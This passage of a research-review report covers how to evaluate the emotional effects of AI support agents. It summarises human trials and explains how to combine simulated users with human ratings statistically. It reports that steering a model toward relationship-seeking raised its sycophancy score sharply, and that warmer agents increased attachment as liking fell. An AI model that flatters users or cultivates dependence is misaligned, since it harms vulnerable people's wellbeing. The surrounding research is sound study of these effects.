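Suppose an agent makes 50 people feel ten points better and 50 people ten points worse, so the true average change is zero. If half of those who feel worse stop answering, the remaining 75 show an average gain of 3.3 points. A control group corrects for this only if the same kinds of people leave both groups.

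Dropout is hardest to avoid in long studies. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later, but only 439 (37%) returned. Much of the loss occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the recruitment platform. People who had used the chatbots more intensively were also less likely to return, as were people with higher wellbeing, so those who did return were not typical of the original group.

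Contented heavy users were therefore especially likely to be missing, which could make heavy use look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical correction based on who returned, but acknowledge that this can't remove bias from characteristics they didn't measure.

People who remained heavily engaged with chatbots had lower wellbeing at the one-year follow-up, and spending less time with others in person statistically explained much of this link. But the survey didn't assign anyone to use a chatbot, and it measured in-person time only at follow-up, when it also measured later chatbot use and wellbeing. Chatbot use may have reduced the time people spent with friends, or people who saw less of their friends may have turned to chatbots. Engagement at the start had no significant direct association with wellbeing at follow-up.

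### The relationship-seeking trials

The most informative trials for work on simulated users are the two by Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, because they measured both momentary mood and wellbeing. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to one in a single session and answered another survey about a month later.

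The researchers wanted agents that differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user, and in as little else as possible. A relationship-seeking agent jokes, expresses emotion, claims to have had experiences and shows interest in its bond with the user. To vary this behavior, they added a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers, to the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B. Adding the full vector (λ = +1) made the model warm and sociable, while subtracting it (λ = −1) made it cold and formal. The trials used five settings of λ, from −1 to +1.

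A written instruction to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can override it. In simulated tests, requests such as "act more like a tool" shifted prompted models by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, but shifted strongly steered versions by less than 0.25 points.

The steering also raised the model's sycophancy score, from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5 in benchmark tests over a slightly wider range. So any benefit from the warmer versions might come partly from flattery.

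In each trial, the researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their own emotional wellbeing or British politics, and gave half of them an agent that remembered earlier conversations. Crossing the three factors let the researchers estimate the effect of each in a single trial. About 90% of those who signed up for the four-week trial reached the last day, and dropout didn't differ between treatments.

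People in the emotional group rated their mood before and after every conversation. Averaged over the month, the warmer versions left people 2.5 points happier on a 100-point scale than the colder versions did, after adjusting for their mood beforehand (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.7). This advantage shrank over time, as mood after talking to the warmer versions fell by 0.12 points per session, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.04 for the colder ones. If both trends were straight lines, the gap would have narrowed from about 3.3 points in the first session to 1.8 in the twentieth.

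Participants' opinions of the agents followed the same pattern. They rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only four points more in the last, and no more helpful overall. A test of one conversation, which is what most simulated users provide, would have measured only the larger, early advantage in engagement.

Kirk and colleagues measured wellbeing by combining questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing into two scores, emotional health and social health. After four weeks, the warmer and colder groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health, which was not statistically significant.

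This null result is much more precise than Replika's. It rules out all but a tiny average difference between warmer and colder versions over four weeks. It doesn't show that talking to an AI has no effect, because both groups talked to one. Most participants also weren't particularly distressed, and people who are might respond differently.

### Growing attachment

Warmth had a clearer effect on attachment. On scales from 0 to 100, people who talked to warmer versions of the agent felt more understood (by 10.3 points) and sadder when the week's conversations ended (by 6.0). They relied on the agent slightly more and felt slightly more comfortable telling it personal things. They also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future (by 5.8 points).

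Over the four weeks, people grew sadder about the conversations ending, especially with the warmer versions, but felt less understood. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the distinction in addiction research between liking something and wanting it. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the agent more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warmer rather than a colder version. The estimate was one more for every 11 when they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warmer agent to people who discussed politics with a colder one.

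These results are a warning sign, but they don't show that people became addicted. The study measured wanting with a single question about feeling sad that the conversations had finished that week, and most of the increase came in the last week, when they were finishing for good. The classification also depended only on whether each trend went up or down, so a slight increase counted as much as a steep one.

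The researchers therefore added a test of behaviour. At the end, participants could leave immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the agent, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, so politeness alone probably doesn't explain why people did it. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials, and the warmer and colder groups didn't differ significantly in how often they said goodbye.

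Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm agent (λ = 0.5), and the warmest version put some people off. The median AI model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as λ = 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

### Talking about feelings or politics

People who spent the month discussing their emotional lives ended it with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.11). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had discussed politics would have better emotional health about 52% of the time.

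Kirk and colleagues tested whether the emotional conversations had done harm by comparing both groups with the people who had talked to the AI in only one session. Emotional health was about the same after a month of emotional conversations as after a single session (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations). It was 0.09 higher after a month of political ones, although the interval printed for this figure, 0.08 to 0.25, isn't centred on it and may contain an error. The researchers conclude that emotional conversations may have taken time people could have spent on something more beneficial, rather than harming them directly.

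That is plausible but uncertain, again because people weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other. Going over the same worries every day might keep them on people's minds, or learning about politics might be more satisfying than expected. The difference is also small enough that another trial might not find it. But in the first session, people had found the emotional conversations more likeable and engaging than the political ones, so a topic can engage people more at first and still be no better for them.

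### Trials that found benefits

The campus trial in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* had more hopeful results. It tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot recommends activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. Researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use it for six weeks or join a waiting list. The app group's advantage in positive affect reached 0.33 standard deviations by the end, and loneliness fell faster in that group. The app had no significant effect on negative affect, depression, anxiety or stress.

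Students' flourishing, a broad measure of how well life is going, fell slightly in the control group over the semester but held steady in the app group. Without a control group, the study would have shown no change and missed the possible benefit.

Comparing students with a waiting list can't rule out that they reported what they thought the researchers wanted, as the study acknowledges. But a general wish to please would probably have lowered reported anxiety as well, and it didn't. Two of the study's authors work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it.

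Before deciding that these trials contradict one another, it helps to compare what each one tested.

| Study | Comparison | Length | Last measurement | Share who reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer and colder versions of one AI | 4 weeks | Last day of use | 90% |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Flourish and a waiting list | 6 weeks | End of use | 70–74% |
| Menzel and colleagues | A breakup chatbot and surveys only | One session | About 36 days later | 68% |
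| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika and word games | 3 weeks | Day 21, plus a short survey 4 weeks later | 85% at day 21 |
| Zhang and colleagues (Character.AI) | Heavier and lighter users, not randomised | About a year | Second survey | 37% |

The two trials with the clearest benefits, Flourish and the breakup chatbot, had control groups that only answered surveys, while the trials with an active comparison found no benefit to wellbeing. Part of the benefit in the first two may therefore come from attention and expectations. But the agents also differed. Flourish recommends things to do, and the breakup chatbot works on one specific belief, whereas Replika and the steered Llama mostly just talk. The existing trials can't separate these explanations, but a trial of Flourish against an equally friendly chatbot that recommends nothing would help.

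Contact with other people may also explain part of the pattern. The Flourish researchers suspect that loneliness fell because the app encouraged students to connect with people around them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, found a similar benefit when people stopped using AI. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or for one day. The one-day group was the control, and its members gave up AI briefly so that both groups would feel they were taking part in the same kind of study.

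Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also saw more people in person. Some members described asking friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. As in the Oxford trial, there was no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the result provides little evidence about using chatbots for comfort.

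Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This figure is less reliable because 76% of the two-week group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the control group.

### What heart rate adds

All of these results rely on what people report, and people may shade their answers to be polite to the researcher. A physical measure might seem more objective. Shimgekar and colleagues had heart-rate data from the 30 people who wore a ring. Their heart rate averaged 76.4 beats per minute during conversations with the chatbot, compared with 80.7 in the hour before and 80.4 in the hour after.

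The obvious explanation for the drop in heart rate is that people sit down to type. The researchers didn't adjust for movement, and heart rate went back up within the hour. They had readings during only 107 conversations, compared with 290 for the hours before and after, so the averages come from partly different sets of conversations. They had no ring data from the other group, and they don't attribute the drop to the chatbot.

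A better test would compare the same people's heart rates while they sat typing to the agent and while they sat typing about something neutral. Even then, a slower heart rate wouldn't show whether someone felt comforted, bored or resigned, because heart rate tracks arousal more closely than pleasure. It could show that a conversation calmed someone's body, and might reveal strain they hadn't noticed, but researchers would still have to ask how the person felt.

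### Why better moods may not mean better wellbeing

Even a simulated user that perfectly predicted how each person would rate their mood after each conversation could mislead a developer choosing between the warmer and colder agents in the Oxford trial. It would correctly predict mood ratings 2.5 points higher for the warmer agents, but those agents did not improve people's emotional health more over a month.

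Part of the gap may exist because a brief improvement in mood barely changes the average. If a conversation makes someone 2.5 points happier for an hour and they are awake for 16, their average mood that day rises by less than 0.2 points. The effect would have to last much longer, or change something else in the person's life, to show up on a questionnaire about the past two weeks.

What people do between conversations also matters. A mood rating on Sunday night can't show whether the woman ever calls her sister, and she might be more likely to call if the agent comforted her less.

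The breakup chatbot may be a real example of such an agent. Menzel and colleagues describe its method as uncomfortable by design, because it challenges people's beliefs instead of agreeing with them. Even so, participants were less distressed a week later. The researchers surveyed them right after the session about things like usability, empathy and trust, but not mood, so nobody knows whether they left the conversation feeling better or worse.

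In the stress study, mood rose more per conversation with the chatbot that had no ring data (about 0.8 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.5), but stress over the four weeks fell more in the ring group. A developer who looked only at mood would have picked the chatbot without ring data. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the opposite results may be due to chance.

These trials don't show that mood and wellbeing are unrelated. The mood difference in the Oxford trial was small, and an agent that reliably raised very distressed people's mood by 20 points might well improve their lives. But the developer would need weeks of data from people to find out, however accurately the simulated user predicted the change in mood on the first evening.

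## How to combine simulated and human measurements

Trials with people are often too small to give precise estimates, and simulated conversations may not reflect how people respond. A developer can combine the two by basing the estimate on people's ratings and using the simulations to adjust for chance differences in who took part.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for fields such as biology, where a model can predict the structures of far more proteins than laboratories can measure. It requires no assumptions about the model's accuracy. Broska, Howes and van Loon applied it to behavioural experiments in *The Mixed Subjects Design* (2025). In this design, people are the gold standard, and a language model's predictions of their behaviour are extra observations that may or may not be informative.

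### The estimator

To use the method on an agent, a developer has n people talk to it and rate their mood before and after. Each person also gets a simulated twin, based on what they wrote about themselves and their trouble beforehand. The twin talks to the same agent and gets an emotion score. The simulator then plays N more people from the same population, whose moods nobody measures. The estimated effect on people's mood is

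θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(S̄_N − S̄_n)

Here Ȳ is the people's average change in mood, S̄_n is the average change in their twins' scores, and S̄_N is the average change for the N extra simulated users. The weight λ determines how much the simulations count.

If the twins' scores rise more than those of the other simulated users, the trial participants were probably easier to comfort than most, so the formula lowers their average a little. If the twins' scores rise less, the formula raises it.

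The original method in effect used a weight of 1. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, made the weight adjustable. At λ = 0, the estimate is just the human average. The best weight depends on ρ, the correlation between people's mood changes and their own twins' score changes. At that weight, the variance of the estimate is

Var(θ̂) = (σ²/n) × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

where σ²/n is the variance with people alone. Extra simulations make n/N smaller, but the saving can never exceed ρ².

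The twins have to hold their own conversations. A model that read the real person's messages would probably predict that person's mood better, but the N extra users have no such messages, and the score has to come from the same procedure in both groups.

### Two agents, 200 people and 10,000 simulations

In this invented example, 100 people talk to agent A and 100 to agent B, and another 5,000 simulated users talk to each agent. Mood changes and score changes both have a standard deviation of 20 points, and ρ is 0.5. With these values, the best weight is about 0.5.

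| Average change | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| People's mood | +6 | +10 |
| Their twins' scores | +21 | +25 |
| Other simulated users' scores | +20 | +27 |
| Combined estimate | +5.5 | +11 |

In the human data alone, agent B leads by 4 points, with a 95% margin of error of 5.5 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Combining the human and simulated measurements gives an estimated lead of 5.5 points, with a margin of 4.8 points. The developer has to commit to the combined analysis before seeing the data.

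The benefit depends almost entirely on ρ.

| ρ | Variance saved | Margin of error for the difference | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.5 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 5.4 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 4.8 | 265 |
| 0.8 | 63% | 3.4 | 537 |

At a correlation of 0.2, 10,000 simulated conversations improve the estimate as much as adding eight people to the study. Running a million would add little more, because the saving is already close to its limit, the square of the correlation (ρ² = 0.04).

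If the developer set the weight λ to 1 when ρ was only 0.2, the variance would be 62% higher than with people alone, which is equivalent to dropping 77 of the 200 people from the study.

### Why constant optimism cancels out

The simulated users in the example improve by about 15 points more than the people do. This gap doesn't bias the result, because the formula uses only the difference between two simulated averages. If the simulator added another 10 points to every score, agent A's simulated averages would be 31 and 30 instead of 21 and 20, and the difference would still be −1.

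Self-preference cancels in the same way. If the simulator favours agent A by 20 points, both of agent A's simulated averages contain the extra 20. The bias cancels only because each agent has its own group of people. A developer who measured the simulator's upward bias with agent A and subtracted it from agent B's score would be assuming that the bias is the same for both.

That assumption can fail. *AutoSim* (2026) studies simulated users of conversational search systems. Where real users found little, a simulator that relied on prompting overestimated search quality by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to change a decision about which system to deploy. If a simulator of distressed people similarly overestimates most where an agent does worst, subtracting a constant would leave the worst agents' scores too high. Uneven overestimation doesn't bias the estimator above, but it can lower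 ρ and so reduce the benefit.

### How much simulated participants have saved

Simulated participants have so far only modestly reduced the amount of human data needed. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an application to moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, this implies a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human decisions.

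In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) simulated answers to survey questions about diet, living standards and politics. When the model knew only people's demographics, its estimate of average daily calories was off by 88%. Correcting it with 100 real answers reduced the error to under 2%. Most of this improvement came from the real answers, since the simulations added only as much precision as six more people would have. The largest gain in any test was 14%. With the weight fixed at 1, each method's average loss was equivalent to discarding 32 to 43 of the 100 people.

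These gains are small because models often predict averages much better than individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested twins based on more than 500 answers per person. In one experiment, on how the framing of a choice affects decisions, the effects were fairly close, at 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in their twins. But within each version of the question, the correlation between people's answers and those of their own twins was 0.003, so the twins were useless for reducing human measurement.

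The relevant correlation between people's results and their twins' results is the one within each condition. If people and twins both do better with agent B, pooling the two agents' data will produce a positive correlation even when the twins do not predict who benefits most. Across the 12 experiments that Wang and colleagues examined, the median correlation within conditions was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, in an experiment where the twins got the direction of the overall effect wrong.

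The twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model. In a separate test on political attitudes, the average correlation was 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini, and the largest reduction in variance with any of the six models was 6.9%. To make up for a sample 10% smaller than planned, the correlation ρ would have to be above about 0.32, because ρ² must exceed the missing share of the sample.

No one seems to have published a value of ρ for simulated emotion scores and people's mood changes. The nearest figures come from models that read the real support conversations in ESConv. Their scores correlated with seekers' ratings at 0.345 for final distress, which would reduce the variance by about 12%, and at 0.06 for improvement, which would reduce it by less than half a percent. Twins have less information than these models did. Kirk and colleagues have released the paired human and simulated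 data from PRISM-X, so anyone can calculate ρ for preferences, though accuracy for individuals was low in that study.

### Raising the correlation

A simple statistical model may do as well as a simulated user. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta et al., 2026) simulated the participants in two trials that encouraged vaccination. In the Swedish trial, adding the simulations was equivalent to recruiting up to 15% more participants, and the gains matched the formula's predictions to within about 0.01 on average. But a regression on the answers to four questions about attitudes to vaccines came within three percentage points of the best model's gain for every treatment. In the Ghanaian trial, neither approach produced a gain distinguishable from zero.

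A developer should therefore ask people a few questions before the conversation, such as how upset they are and whether they want advice, and try a regression on the answers before using simulations. If the trial's analysis already adjusts for those answers, the simulations help only to the extent that they predict something the answers don't.

Averaging several runs for each simulated person should also help, because part of each score is random. If differences between runs of the same profile account for half the variance in scores, averaging four runs raises a correlation of 0.3 to about 0.38. Using 10,000 extra conversations for 2,500 profiles, with four runs each, would then reduce the estimate's variance by 13% instead of 9%. The simulated twins of the human participants would also need four runs each. In a related result, Batistoni and colleagues lost most of the gain when they replaced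 each predicted probability of vaccination with a random yes or no.

More information about each person may help too. In *PERSONAJUDGE* by He, Qi and colleagues (2026), models predicted which of two chatbot responses a particular person would prefer. Examples of that person's earlier judgments and reasoning improved accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points. But Wang and colleagues found that richer descriptions helped some models and hurt others, so a developer would have to test whether more information improves predictions of mood.

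Even with a good simulator, most of the budget should go to human data. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) gives an example with invented data in which predictions correlate with outcomes at roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For a $5,000 budget, at $5 per person and one cent per prediction, the package recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants, which means spending 97% of the budget on human data.

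### What breaks the method

The people and the extra simulated users must come from the same population. Suppose the 200 people are mildly stressed members of an online panel, while a language model invents 10,000 characters in severe distress. If agent B's simulated average is 12 points lower only because the extra characters are harder to comfort, a weight of 0.5 wrongly takes 6 points off B's estimate. The error cancels in the comparison with agent A only if A loses the same amount, and one agent may respond to severe distress better than the other.

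SAGE's invented characters therefore can't serve as the extra users. One solution is to collect descriptions from a large pool of people who might use the agent and randomly choose 200 of them for the trial. Simulating each of those 200 people 50 times would not work, because it adds no information about anyone else.

Reusing a correction on a new population is also risky. Wang and colleagues applied corrections from one American sample to simulated members of another. With one of the six models, the corrected estimates remained about 29 points from the first sample's human results, even with 500 people's answers. Nobody had asked the second sample the same questions, so its true results are unknown.

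A correction also applies only to the agent that people talked to. If the developer trains agent B further on the emotion score, the old human ratings no longer describe it. Changing the simulator is easier, since the developer can keep the human ratings and rerun the twins and extra users with the new simulator.

The human answers used for correction should come from people whose answers were not used to train the simulator. Otherwise the simulator could learn those people's answers, and its errors would look smaller than they are for everyone else. Krsteski and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of human answers, using most of them for correction worked better than using most of them for training.

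Very small samples are also a problem, because the developer has to estimate the best weight from the same few people. With large samples, the simulations are guaranteed not to make the estimate worse. When Wang and colleagues estimated the weight from limited data, the variance often increased.

The most serious mistake is measuring the wrong human outcome. If people rate their mood right after the conversation, the method estimates only that mood, however many simulations the developer adds. In the four-week Oxford trial, the method might have narrowed the margin of error around the 2.5-point difference in mood without revealing that emotional health was no better. It also can't correct for people who exaggerate out of politeness, or for a follow-up that misses the people who felt worse.

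If Ȳ comes from a later wellbeing questionnaire instead, the emotion score can still serve as the prediction, but it will probably correlate only weakly with the questionnaire results. Nearly all the information would then come from the human measurements.

### What simulation can do alone

A developer doesn't need people's ratings for every use of a simulated user. The evidence required depends on the claim.

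| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The agent can fail in this way | A simulated conversation that a person has read and judged |
| The new version does worse on our test | Both versions run on the same simulated test |
| Agent B is better than agent A | A check that the simulator ranks similar agents as people do |
| People feel better after talking to the agent | People's mood ratings before and after, with a comparison group |
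| People fare better | Wellbeing questionnaires weeks later, in a randomised trial |

Developers can use simulated users to find failures without measuring outcomes in people. If a simulated user mentions suicide and the agent tells them to sleep on it, the developer should fix that, whatever the emotion score. But finding no failures is weak evidence that the agent is safe. If 300 simulated conversations contain no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1% in conversations of that kind. It could be much higher with real people, who may be more confused or less cooperative.

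Developers can also run a *regression test*, a comparison between two versions of an agent, without human participants. The developer keeps the simulated user, judge, scenarios, starting score and turn limit the same, and runs the old version twice to see how much scores vary by chance. With 100 scenarios and a standard deviation of 25 points in the change per scenario, the margin of error for the average change is about 5 points. A larger drop is a reason to read the transcripts. A rise shows only that the new version does better with the simulated user, which may not hold for people.

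A developer who uses a simulator to choose between agents needs to check that it ranks them correctly. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) describes testing a simulator on systems whose relative performance is already known. For emotional support, these could include a good agent, a copy that interrupts with advice, and one that always replies "I see". A simulator that ranks these wrongly is unusable. But such different agents are easy to rank, so the developer also needs human comparisons between agents about as similar as the ones under consideration.

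The check should measure the size of the simulator's bias towards one agent over another, as well as whether it ranks the agents correctly. Suppose people do 4 points better with agent B, but the simulator's bias adds 5 points to agent A's score relative to agent B's. Agent A will appear to lead by 1 point, and running more simulations will make this wrong result look more certain. The protocol in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) therefore rules out using simulation alone if the estimated bias is at least as large as the effect of interest.

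A simulator that converses realistically still needs this check. In *AutoSim*, training a simulator until a classifier could no longer tell it from real users made its estimates of search quality more accurate. But in the vaccination study, models trained on part of the trial closely matched vaccination rates and still didn't predict the treatments' effects. Their typical error in Sweden was 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for a forecast that no treatment had any effect.

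Simulation can also narrow down a long list of prompts before a human trial. A developer with 20 prompts might simulate them all and test the best three with people. Hullman and colleagues warn that language models tend to exaggerate effects and often find effects where human studies found none, so the simulated results still need to be confirmed with people. Including one prompt that did badly in simulation in the human trial would help to show whether simulation is screening out good prompts.

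Any claim that users feel or fare better needs outcomes measured in people, because simulations alone can be badly wrong. Batistoni and colleagues report that four models trained on related studies predicted that a small payment would change Swedish vaccination rates by 45, 20, 8 and −5 percentage points, while the actual effect was an increase of 4.7 points.

### What to report

Readers can judge a claim about an agent's emotional effect only if they know how the developer measured it. A report should include:

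- the model and version in each role (agent, simulated user and judge), with the prompts, starting score and turn limit, and whether the agent was trained on the score
- what happened to both the ranking and the size of the scores when the developer swapped the simulated user and the judge, ideally in a crossed design
- how many people took part, how the developer recruited them, how distressed they were, and how many finished
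- the exact question people answered, when they answered it, and what the comparison group did
- if the developer combined the two kinds of data, the correlation within each agent, the weight, where the extra profiles came from, and the estimate from people alone

A developer who has only simulated data should say so in the same sentence as the result. For example, they could write "Agent B scored 7 points higher with simulated users", but the data don't yet support the claim that agent B makes users feel better.

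With the human data from the example above, the developer could write: "Among 200 adults from an online panel, mood on a 100-point scale rose 5.5 points more after one conversation with agent B than with agent A (95% interval 0.7 to 10.3). The human ratings alone gave a difference of 4 points (−1.5 to 9.5)." This shows readers how much the result depends on the simulations, and that the developer did not measure how people felt the next day.
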